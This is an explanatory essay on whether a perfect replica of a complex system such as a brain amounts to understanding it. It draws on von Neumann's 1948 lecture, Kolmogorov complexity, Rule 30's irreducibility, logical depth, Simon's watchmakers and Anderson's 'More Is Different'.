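# Understanding a Complex System: Finding Its Principles or Reproducing Its Parts

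## Is a perfect copy an explanation?

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from those parts on their own. Brains, living cells, economies and large artificial neural networks are common examples. Scientists disagree about what it takes to understand such a system. Some look for governing principles, which are short general statements from which many features of the system's behaviour follow. Others try to reproduce the system piece by piece, and think either that a working reproduction is enough for understanding or that no short set of principles exists.

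Suppose engineers build a replica of a particular brain, meaning a machine with one component for every component of the brain, wired together in the same way, and find that it behaves just as the brain does. Many scientists would say that we still didn't understand the brain, because we would now have two unexplained objects instead of one.

1. The replica behaves like the original.
2. Making the replica requires knowing only the parts and their connections.
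3. Understanding a system requires being able to answer questions about why it behaves as it does, and what it would do if something were different.
4. So having the replica is not, by itself, understanding.

Someone with a replica can answer many "what if" questions by changing it and watching what happens. The argument therefore also assumes that finding an answer by running the replica is worth less than being able to predict it, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

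In 1945 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that the best material model for a cat "is another, or preferably the same cat". BioMed Central's *how to model a cat and how not* (2014) opens with this line. A cat's owner would learn nothing new about cats from a second cat that matched the first in every respect. In *Computational Neuroscience*, Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988) raised the same concern about computer models of the brain. As modellers add variables and parameters to make a simulation more realistic, they risk making it "as poorly understood as the nervous system itself".

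### Neurons, simulations and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending out a brief electrical pulse of standard shape called a spike. The spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neurons more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes that strength, which is a large part of how animals learn. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

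A simulation of brain tissue is a computer program that stores numbers for the state of each part, such as a cell's voltage, and repeatedly applies a rule to calculate the next moment's numbers from the current ones. Modellers choose how much detail to include. The simplest model neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, while more realistic ones track the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built a model of the more realistic kind for the squid's giant nerve fibre, and Sejnowski and colleagues recount that it predicted the speed of the spike to within 10 percent.

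*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap for copying brains into software, distinguishes simulation from emulation, which is stricter. A system with state x(t) at time t and inputs I changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs O depend on its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The replica in the thought experiment is an emulation because it produces the same results by the same internal rule.

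An imitation of a person and an emulation of their brain would respond differently to new questions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, though, it will most likely make up a memory, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

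An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on layers of neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number. The result goes on to the next layer. The weights determine what the network computes, so the same layout can sort photographs with one set of weights and do something quite different with another.

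Training a network starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions of times or more. The engineers choose the examples, the layout and the measure of error, but they don't set the weights by hand or choose the method by which the finished network solves its task. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Carlos Zednik attributes the opacity of these systems to this lack of influence. He argues that knowing what such a system represents helps far more in explaining what it does than knowing its individual weights.

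A trained network is stored as a file, so anyone who has the file can make a perfect replica by copying it. The thought experiment describes something people routinely do with these systems.

### Which premise each side rejects

Few people deny that a good enough replica would behave like its original, though "exactly like" is too strong. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a three-neuron system can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently. A brain very plausibly has chaotic dynamics too. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise, and the argument requires no more than that.

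The claim that builders need only parts and connections is much more open to dispute. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom offer it as a hypothesis that a database of the necessary low-level facts, together with the local rules that carry brain states from one moment to the next, should be enough. They consider knowing why a patch of cortex is organised as it is "logically separate" from knowing what that organisation is, and they think it entirely possible to know all the components and interactions without any insight into how they produce intelligence. But they soon add that builders need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some grasp of high-level behaviour to test what they have built.

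The hypothesis also depends on scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, events stop mattering individually. This holds for a laser, whose light physicists can model as it grows and decays without following the atoms, but not for a turbulent fluid. Nobody knows at what level, if any, it holds for a brain. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat it as an open empirical question whether a faithful copy must include hormones, diffusing signal molecules, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or the shapes of individual proteins. An opponent can object that if deciding what counts as a part already takes a good theory of the brain, nobody could finish a replica without one.

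Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer, goes further. In Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part Two*, he argues that we can claim to understand the brain only once we have captured every component, interaction and emergent phenomenon in mathematical terms, and that running that mathematics to recreate the world we experience would be the definitive proof. On this view, building the replica brings understanding because its builders have to write everything down. In *The Markram Interviews Part One*, Markram describes the rival view as holding that one understands a complex system only by squeezing out detail until an essence remains. He objects that a single mutation can change a person's talents and personality.

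Markram is right that a mutation may matter enormously, and a theory that discards it will get some things wrong. But the builders' equations describe only the parts. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of coherent oscillations, rhythms in which many neurons fire together and which may help to bind perceptions into concepts. If such rhythms arise from the low-level properties of neurons, a correct simulation will produce them even if its builders never notice them or know what they are for. A working copy therefore does not show that anyone has described "every emergent phenomenon", which is a much bigger demand.

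The premise about "why" and "what if" has wide support among working scientists. Many of them take understanding to be a mental model that lets them predict how a system would behave under different conditions, according to Medindia's *questions raised on simulation of brain*, a news account of a paper by the philosopher Kathinka Evers and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai. Cashin-Garbutt (2022), in *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, collected the views of neuroscientists who had given seminars at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London. One of them, Zahid Padamsey, says that a supercomputer simulating every atom of a brain would predict the brain accurately, but "we wouldn't understand anything" because the model has too many parameters. Padamsey sees understanding as a kind of compression, in which we understand more when we need fewer parameters for the same predictive power.

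To Ben Hayden, in the same collection, it doesn't matter whether anyone understands the brain in the abstract, as long as research lightens the burden of addiction or depression. A replica that could be used to test treatments would do very well by that standard.

Another, more radical objection is that there may be no short answers to "why", a possibility that the mathematician John von Neumann raised for parts of the brain in 1948. Someone who takes this view can grant that a replica leaves us without principles but argue that it is pointless to complain about this, since the full wiring is already the shortest true answer.

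### "Black box" and "reductionism"

Both sides use these two terms, and each term has two meanings that pull apart.

In the older usage, a black box is a system whose inside is hidden. W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) reserves black box theory for systems that cannot be fully observed directly. Writers on machine learning use the term more loosely. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) calls a model a black box if its internals are unknown to the observer, or are known but make no sense to humans. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) likewise includes both functions that a company keeps secret and functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Revealing a system's internals ends the secrecy but does not make them easier to understand.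 A replica is open to inspection from the start, so if it is a black box, that is because nobody can understand what they see.

"Reductionism" is worse, because its two meanings are close to opposites here. The physicist Steven Weinberg separated them in "Reductionism Redux", a 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books. Petty reductionism explains things by their constituents. For example, a diamond is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Grand reductionism traces nature back to simple universal laws. Einstein's account of gravity is reductionist only in the grand sense, because it explained Newton's theory by a new principle, general relativity, and not by what things are made of.

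The two kinds of reductionism can be more plainly called reduction to parts and reduction to principles. A replica carries reduction to parts as far as it can go, but may involve no reduction to principles. Two critics can therefore have the same complaint about brain simulation even if one calls it too reductionist and the other calls it not reductionist enough. Weinberg adds that reductionism as a view of nature does not determine how to do research. The physics of air and water makes cold fronts what they are, but forecasters still do better to think about the fronts themselves. Similarly, someone can accept that physics governs everything in the brain and still look for the brain's principles at the level of circuits or behaviour.

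### Four tests of understanding

Evidence is easier to judge against a definite standard than against a feeling of insight. Scientists have proposed several, and four are specific enough to use.

Gao and Ganguli (2015) say in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that they would be reluctant to say they understood how the brain produces behaviour if they could predict that behaviour only by running a detailed circuit model. They use the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Fluid mechanics partly meets this standard. An engineer can usually tell whether water in a pipe will run smoothly or turbulently from a single number, computed from the speed, width and viscosity of the flow. Feynman credited the idea to Paul Dirac, in a passage reproduced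 in *Paul Dirac* (2015). Today in Science History quotes Dirac as saying that he understood an equation when he could "predict the properties of its solutions, without actually solving it".

**Knowing the effect of a change in advance.** Sarah Ruediger, another of the neuroscientists in Cashin-Garbutt's collection, says that her field can already interfere with brain activity and record what follows, but lacks a description of the computation that explains why the interference changes behaviour as it does. A replica makes such experiments easier to run, but there are a great many of them. A system of 1,000 parts allows 1,000 removals of a single part, 499,500 of a pair and about 166 million of three. Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain* makes the related objection to whole-brain models that complex behaviour will probably come from many components interacting, so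 removing them one at a time may teach very little.

A principle should hold for more than the one object that suggested it. Gao and Ganguli recommend studying every model that fits the data, not just one, and they cite work on the network of genes and proteins that controls cell division in yeast. Researchers found an enormous number of possible networks that would do the same job, and only 3 percent of them were more robust than the one yeast has. This suggests that evolution favoured robustness. Even an exact copy of the yeast network could not have shown this, because the evidence comes from comparing it with networks that yeast does not have.

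**Building the thing from one's own design.** Joe Paton, also in Cashin-Garbutt's collection, calls building a brain the litmus test for understanding it, though the result need not be an exact replica, since builders may be able to leave out much of the biology. *How Brains Are Built* (Granger, 2017) gives artificial kidneys as a successful example. They use circuits and tiny fluid channels instead of cells, and they keep patients alive because their designers knew what a kidney does. Granger opens with a line ascribed to Feynman, "If I cannot build it, I do not understand it." The line means that being able to build a thing is necessary for understanding it, not that it is sufficient, although people often cite it in favour of replicas.

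Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot build a solar system. Machine-learning engineers build networks that work but often cannot predict what those networks will do, because the engineers designed the training, which then produced the solution. So passing one test is evidence of some understanding, but not of everything the other tests measure.

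### A worked example: the adder

Binary addition is small enough to try this out. A 4-bit adder is a circuit that takes two numbers between 0 and 15, each written as four binary digits, and outputs their sum. There are 16 × 16 = 256 input pairs. The sum can be as large as 30, which takes five binary digits, so a full table of answers needs 256 × 5 = 1,280 bits. For 8-bit numbers, there are 65,536 pairs and nine-bit answers, so the table needs 589,824 bits. For 32-bit numbers, it would need about 6 × 10²⁰ bits.

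The carry rule replaces all of these tables. Start at the right-hand column with a carry of 0, and in each column look at three digits, the two in the column and the carry:

- write 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and otherwise write 0;
- carry 1 to the next column if at least two of the three are 1, and otherwise carry 0.

The last carry becomes the leading digit of the answer. For 6 (0110) plus 7 (0111), the columns from right to left give 1, 0, 1, 1 with a final carry of 0, so the answer is 01101, or 13. The two lines are the same for numbers of any width.

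A person could build a working 4-bit adder without knowing that it adds. They would only need to solder together about twenty logic gates, which are small circuits that each combine a few binary signals into one, by following a list of which output connects to which input.

Someone who knows the rule can tell without running anything that the sum of two even numbers will end in 0. If a wire breaks so that no carry passes from the second column to the third, they can predict that the answer will be 4 too low whenever a carry should have crossed, which happens for 96 of the 256 pairs, and correct otherwise. The copyist can discover this by cutting the wire and trying all 256 pairs. To make an 8-bit adder, the copyist needs another wiring list, while someone who knows the rule can design one using transistors, water valves or other suitable parts.

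Sejnowski and colleagues make the same point with a slide rule. A mechanical explanation describes how the user lines up marks, moves the slider and reads off a result, but it doesn't explain why this multiplies two numbers. A computational explanation does, by adding that the marks stand for logarithms and that adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers.

The example favours the critics of replicas in two ways. First, it leaves out what a copyist could learn from the copy. A clever copyist could find the carry rule by testing a working adder on all 256 inputs, and a replica of a brain would be excellent for experiments for the same reason. More seriously, the example uses addition, which has a short rule, but most tables have none. There are 2¹²⁸⁰ possible tables of 256 five-digit binary answers and fewer than 2¹²⁷⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,270 bits,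 so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by even eleven bits. For nearly all tables, no description is much shorter than the table itself.

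## 1948 onwards: can a brain be described more briefly than by its own wiring?

In September 1948 John von Neumann suggested that it might be impossible to describe parts of the brain more briefly than by their wiring, just as a table without a pattern can't be shortened. He made the suggestion in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena to an audience that included psychologists and physiologists. By "automata" he meant both computers and living organisms. He estimated that the machines of the day had at most about a million parts, while the human nervous system had some ten billion neurons, and he thought nobody had any experience of systems as complicated as the nervous system.

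### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann started from a theorem by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who had replaced the real neuron with a much simpler one. In his version, each idealised neuron has a threshold of 1 or 2, and each of its inputs either excites or inhibits it. It fires one time step later if the number of active exciting inputs reaches the threshold and no inhibiting input is active. With two exciting inputs, a threshold of 2 gives "A and B" and a threshold of 1 gives "A or B". One exciting and one inhibiting input give "A but not B". A single neuron with three exciting inputs and a threshold of 2 can compute the adder's carry, because it fires exactly when at least two of the three digits are 1.

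McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of such neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The simplest case is a behaviour that depends only on the present inputs. For each combination of inputs that should produce an output, the network has a small group of neurons that fires only for that combination. All the groups connect to an output neuron, which fires if any of them does. If the behaviour also depends on the past, the network needs loops to store what has happened. Conversely, the behaviour of any such network can be described in finitely many words, since a complete wiring list is itself such a description.

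Some people had claimed that no mechanism could do what a nervous system does. Von Neumann thought the theorem refuted this claim, because it showed that a network could produce any behaviour that could be described, and he was confident that any particular piece of behaviour could be described. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the description is.

Von Neumann's example was "visual analogy", the ability to see that different things have the same shape. It is easy to describe how an organism could class any two straight-sided triangles together. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles only hinted at by shading. Including each of these makes the description longer, and its boundaries are still vague. Recognising triangles is only a small part of recognising shapes, which is a tiny part of analogy in general. He saw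 no basis for saying whether a full description would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some wholly impractical number.

It was therefore possible, von Neumann argued, that "the connection pattern of the visual brain itself is the simplest logical expression" of visual analogy. In simple systems, the principles are shorter to describe than the network that embodies them. In extremely complex ones, the network might be shorter to describe than its principles, and looking for a precise verbal definition might be futile. He hedged all of this with "possible" and "not at all unlikely". He added that some results in modern logic pointed the same way, but he didn't say which.

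Even so, von Neumann believed that understanding the nervous system required a new, essentially logical theory. The logic of his day dealt only with whether a result could be reached in a finite number of steps, however large. The new theory would also have to account for the number of steps and the small probability of failure at each one. He expected it to have more in common with thermodynamics than with existing logic.

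In the discussion afterwards, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in limiting the theorem to what people can put into words. Von Neumann replied that the words must also be few enough to read in a lifetime, and that this was the real difficulty. But he guessed that people could write a purely descriptive account of the nervous system's outward behaviour in perhaps 10 or 20 years. A network built from that account would probably be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. A network with one group of neurons for each combination of inputs does grow very quickly, since 300 on-or-off inputs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

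This reply is hard to reconcile with the lecture. Someone who wrote 10,000 words a day for 20 years would produce 73 million words, or roughly 3.5 billion bits of text. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a plain list of connections would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly a million times as much. If the guess was right, a description of what the brain does could be far shorter than its wiring. Perhaps von Neumann had a looser description in mind when he answered Gerard. He went on to ask of the nervous system, "What are the principles of its organization?"

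The theorem shows that some network can do the job, but not how a given brain does it. McCulloch, who was also there, drew the more practical conclusion that finding this out requires the brain's wiring diagram, which anatomists had rarely provided in enough detail.

### The shortest program

Von Neumann had no exact definition of "simplest description", but one appeared in the 1960s. *Kolmogorov complexity* defines an object's Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed language, that outputs the object. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov first published on the idea in 1963. The choice of language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have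 a complexity of about a million bits.

The counting argument about the adder's tables works for strings of any length. Only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs are more than c bits shorter than a string of n bits, and each prints at most one string. So of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, fewer than 1 in 2ᶜ can be printed by such a program. For c = 10 that is fewer than 1 in 1,024, and for c = 20 fewer than one in a million.

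In these terms, von Neumann suggested that the wiring of the visual brain is close to the shortest program for what it does. The wiring list sets an upper limit on the length of that program, since anyone who has the list can run it. How much shorter a description could be is an open question.

No general method can answer this question. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A short program could then use it to search all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because only very long programs can print such a string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that any consistent set of axioms has a limit, and that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Finding a short description of the visual brain would therefore refute von Neumann's suggestion,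 but nobody can expect a proof that no such description exists.

### Why a brain is not a random string

The counting argument is about strings picked at random from all possible strings, but a brain grows from a single cell under the influence of a genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs of 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits. The list of connections is some 600,000 times longer, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Von Neumann said in the lecture that a gene probably contains "only general pointers, general cues" and not a complete description of what it helps to build. He thought we would be very far from understanding nature if we didn't try to penetrate such simplifications.

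This is good evidence that the general plan of a human brain has a short description, but weaker evidence that any particular adult's brain does. Chance and decades of experience also shape the connections, and an exact description would have to include their effects. The genome does nothing outside a living cell, so the cell's machinery should also count towards the length of the description.

We may not need an exact description, though. The positions and speeds of all the molecules in a litre of gas have no short description, but the pressure of the gas follows from its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules. Likewise, it might be impossible to shorten the description of a brain's wiring much, even if the things we care about in the brain follow short rules.

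The biologist Paul Weiss made a remark in the 1948 discussion that supports this. Weiss observed that a nervous system produces much the same result even after its pathways have changed in many unpredictable ways, and asked how any machine could be prepared for so many kinds of damage. Von Neumann answered that a design needs to anticipate errors only in general terms, and can then cope with a vast range of irrelevant detail. Neither of them applied this to the idea that the wiring is its own simplest description, but it counts against that idea. If many different wirings can recognise triangles equally well, a list of one of them contains a lot that has nothing to do with recognising triangles. (Engineers can often delete many of the weights of a trained artificial network with little loss, too.)

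*what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a blog post on logical depth, uses Occam's razor to argue that such surplus detail makes an explanation worse. A program that is s bits longer than necessary contains s bits' worth of ad hoc assumptions when treated as an explanation of its output. By this standard, a wiring list is a good explanation only if it can't be made much shorter.

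### Rule 30: a short rule without a known shortcut

Sometimes we have a very short description of a system and still can't predict much about it. The best-known example is a cellular automaton that the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram began studying in the early 1980s. It consists of rows of cells, each white (0) or black (1), and the three cells above a cell determine its colour. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, and this one is Rule 30:

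new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

"Centre OR right" is 1 if at least one of those two cells is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two sides differ. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle cell of the last row depends on the three cells above it, which are 0, 1 and 1. "Centre OR right" is 1 and the left cell is 0. These differ, so the new cell is 1. The centre column so far is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

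The column stays irregular for as far as anyone has computed it. Wolfram (2019) reports 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*. That is about 25,000 more than half, which is consistent with chance, since a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss half by around 16,000. Wolfram also tried many statistical tests and found no significant departure from randomness. Yet the Kolmogorov complexity of those billion cells is tiny, because a program needs only the rule and the number of rows to generate them.

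The obvious way to find the nth cell of the column is to fill in the pattern above it, which takes on the order of n² cell updates. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can work out what it will do without going through almost as many steps as the system itself. He says traditional science usually assumed that finding a system's underlying rules would make it fairly easy to predict. But even if we know an irreducible system's rules and starting state perfectly, we can't predict what it will do without simulating it.

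Some rules similar to Rule 30 do have shortcuts. If the three cells above are p, q and r, Rule 150 makes the new cell 1 (black) when p + q + r is odd, while Rule 30 does so when p + q + r + qr is odd. Under Rule 150, if we number the rows from 1, the cell next to the centre is black when the row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. That cell is black in row 8 (1000 in binary) and white in row 12 (1100). For row one billion, we need to look at only 30 binary digits.

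A system can also look complicated and still have a shortcut. Wolfram describes an automaton whose rows are the successive powers of 2 written in decimal. The rows look disorderly, but repeated squaring gives any cell in row n with roughly n(log n)³ operations instead of n².

### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 30

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column:

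1. Does it always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually start to repeat?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell always take at least on the order of n steps?

All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about one project's attempt to answer the first. Even a "yes" to the third would not establish full irreducibility, because n steps are far fewer than n². Wolfram expects that known regularities in the pattern could bring the work below n².

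There has been some progress on the first question. In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Rule 30 can also be run sideways, so two neighbouring columns determine the whole pattern to their left. If both were periodic, everything to their left would be periodic too, but the starting row isn't. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proved that no column ever becomes constant when the pattern starts from a finite set of black cells. Jen's work had already ruled out a column that stays black. Nobody yet knows whether the centre column could end up alternating between black and white, or repeating a longer pattern.

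More is known about the edges. Diagonals parallel to the left edge eventually repeat, and those on the right have a nested structure, as Rowland showed in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006). But the periods grow as one moves inwards. The 54th diagonal from the right edge repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column keeps crossing deeper diagonals, so these results don't determine what happens there. The newer theorems in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) don't either. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that if the starting row is chosen by fair coin tosses, every later cell is black with probability exactly one half. That proof doesn't cover a start from a single black cell.

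These results weaken the argument that it is pointless to look for principles in an irreducible system. Condrey's theorem covers infinitely many rows, so running Rule 30 could never have proved it. The theorem meets the standard of Feynman and Dirac because it describes a property of the solution without solving for it. The centre column may have no shortcut, even though other facts about the same pattern follow from a page of algebra.

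Wolfram thinks irreducibility leaves room for theory. His *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (2026) builds a general theory of biological form on it, in which simple rules produce irreducibly complex behaviour and evolution then acts on the results. *The limited upside of interpretability* uses irreducibility to argue against explaining large AI models in fine detail, but grants that coarser models can still make reliable predictions of limited scope.

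Irreducibility does help the defenders of replicas in one respect. If some questions about a brain have no shortcut, running a copy is the best anyone can do to answer them, so the need to run a replica is not a flaw in it.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that includes the time, called logical depth. Wikipedia's *Logical depth* defines it as the time needed to compute a string with a program at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance s matters because a slightly longer program can be far faster.

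| A string of a million bits | Shortest program | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | About a million steps |
| Coin tosses | Almost certainly about a million bits | About a million steps |
| Rule 30's centre column | Very short | On the order of 10¹² cell updates by the direct method |

The zeros and the coin tosses are shallow. The centre column is deeper, unless somebody finds a short program that prints it much faster.

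Bennett rejected computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation, as a measure of complexity because it does not distinguish a system capable of complex behaviour from one in which such behaviour has occurred. The McCulloch–Pitts theorem likewise shows what suitable networks could do, but does not describe the long history of evolution and learning that produced the networks in our brains.

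Depth also complicates Padamsey's view that understanding is a kind of compression. The carry rule is short and quick to apply. A genome is also short compared with a brain, but nobody can tell from reading one how its owner will recognise a triangle, because the brain has to grow first. So a short description helps us understand a system only if we can work out the system's behaviour from it with a reasonable amount of effort.

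### Bonini's paradox and the full-size map

Model builders face a practical version of von Neumann's problem. In 1963 Charles Bonini, a business professor at Stanford, published a computer simulation of decision-making in a firm. John Dutton and William Starbuck later stated what became known as Bonini's paradox: "As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes less understandable." They also said that as a model becomes more realistic, it becomes just as hard to understand as the process it represents. Sejnowski and colleagues worried about the same problem in detailed models of the brain.

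The paradox does not always hold, because a new principle can make a model both more accurate and easier to understand. Kepler's ellipses, for example, were simpler than the old systems of circles upon circles and fitted the planets' motions better. The paradox applies when modellers improve the fit only by adding parts, which is how one builds a replica.

Lewis Carroll took the idea to its limit in *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893). A character, Mein Herr, describes a country whose map-makers kept increasing the scale until they had a map of a mile to the mile. Nobody ever spread it out, because the farmers objected that it would cover the fields and shut out the sunlight. The people now use the country itself as the map, which Mein Herr says works nearly as well. The joke resembles von Neumann's suggestion that an object may be the simplest description of itself.

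But a replica has uses that Carroll's map does not. We can stop it, return it to an earlier state, cut a connection and run it again, none of which we can do with a living person's brain. Weather forecasters already work this way, running a large model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how often it rains. Their forecasts are useful even though no forecaster reads through all the numbers inside the model. Wolfram points out that we can always run a system as an experiment, even when there is no theoretical shortcut.

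But an experiment covers only the cases that someone tries, for as long as they run it. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps, then keeps a fixed value for at least a million more. Anyone who stopped after 200 steps would have had no reason to expect this. A more extreme case is the logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to n. Its estimate is slightly too high for every large n that anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some large n below 10³¹⁷.

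## 1952 to the 1980s: the case that complexity rests on a few principles

Almost no possible system has a short description, so anyone who hopes to find principles in a brain needs a reason to think that brains are unusual. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that the complex systems in nature are mostly hierarchies, whose parts consist of smaller parts, because few other complex systems would have had time to evolve.

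### The two watchmakers

Simon's argument starts with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora makes units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a bigger unit, and joins ten bigger units into a watch, so a phone call undoes only the unit he is working on.

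Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time one of them adds a part. Tempus completes a watch only after 1,000 uninterrupted additions in a row, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Each of Hora's units needs only ten, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9. Simon estimated the ratio of their working times from three numbers:

- Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 + 10 + 1), and Tempus only one;
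- an interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20;
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. The estimate is somewhat too high because it leaves out the work that goes into the units Hora finishes. If we count every part added, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus still does roughly 2,000 times as much work.

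The same thing can happen without a watchmaker. If parts meet at random and some combinations are stable, the stable ones last long enough to become parts of something bigger. Simon didn't take the figure of 4,000 seriously for biology, but he still thought that how long a complex form takes to evolve depends on how many stable forms there are along the way.

He made a similar point about solving problems. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 10²⁰ combinations, and a thief would have to try half of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can find each setting separately, in about 500 tries altogether.

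### Nearly independent parts

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room will even out after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

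In such systems, each part behaves over short periods almost as if the others weren't there. Over long periods, each part responds only to the overall state of the others, not to their details. Once the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures across the building.

Grouping the parts of a system can make its description much shorter. In the worst case, a description of a system of 1,000 parts has to cover all 499,500 pairs. If the parts fall into 100 groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only through their averages, it has to cover only 4,500 pairs within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups.

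Simon agreed with von Neumann that a structure might have no description shorter than itself. If no aspect of it can be inferred from any other, he wrote, "it is its own simplest description". But he thought hierarchies tend to repeat a few kinds of part many times, as proteins do with twenty amino acids, and that most of their parts barely affect each other.

He also acknowledged that if some important complex systems are not hierarchies, we may fail to notice or understand them, so the world may look more hierarchical than it is. He remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Two neurons that are far apart may therefore belong to the same group, and only measurement can show whether a brain's wiring falls into nearly independent groups.

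### Anderson's "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) fully accepted that the same simple laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, although many people quote him against reductionism. He rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the world. He argued that psychology is not applied biology, nor biology applied chemistry, because at each level of complexity "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary".

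So Anderson favoured looking for principles, and denied only that the lowest-level ones are enough. His view does not support the idea that the brain's principles would follow from a good enough account of molecules.

His main evidence was about symmetry. The laws that govern atoms are symmetrical here between left and right. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither side, as we would expect from the laws. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of the rate, and nobody had measured this happening in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and those that living things make all twist the same way and never flip. The laws are still symmetrical,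 but we can no longer use them to work out which way a given molecule twists.

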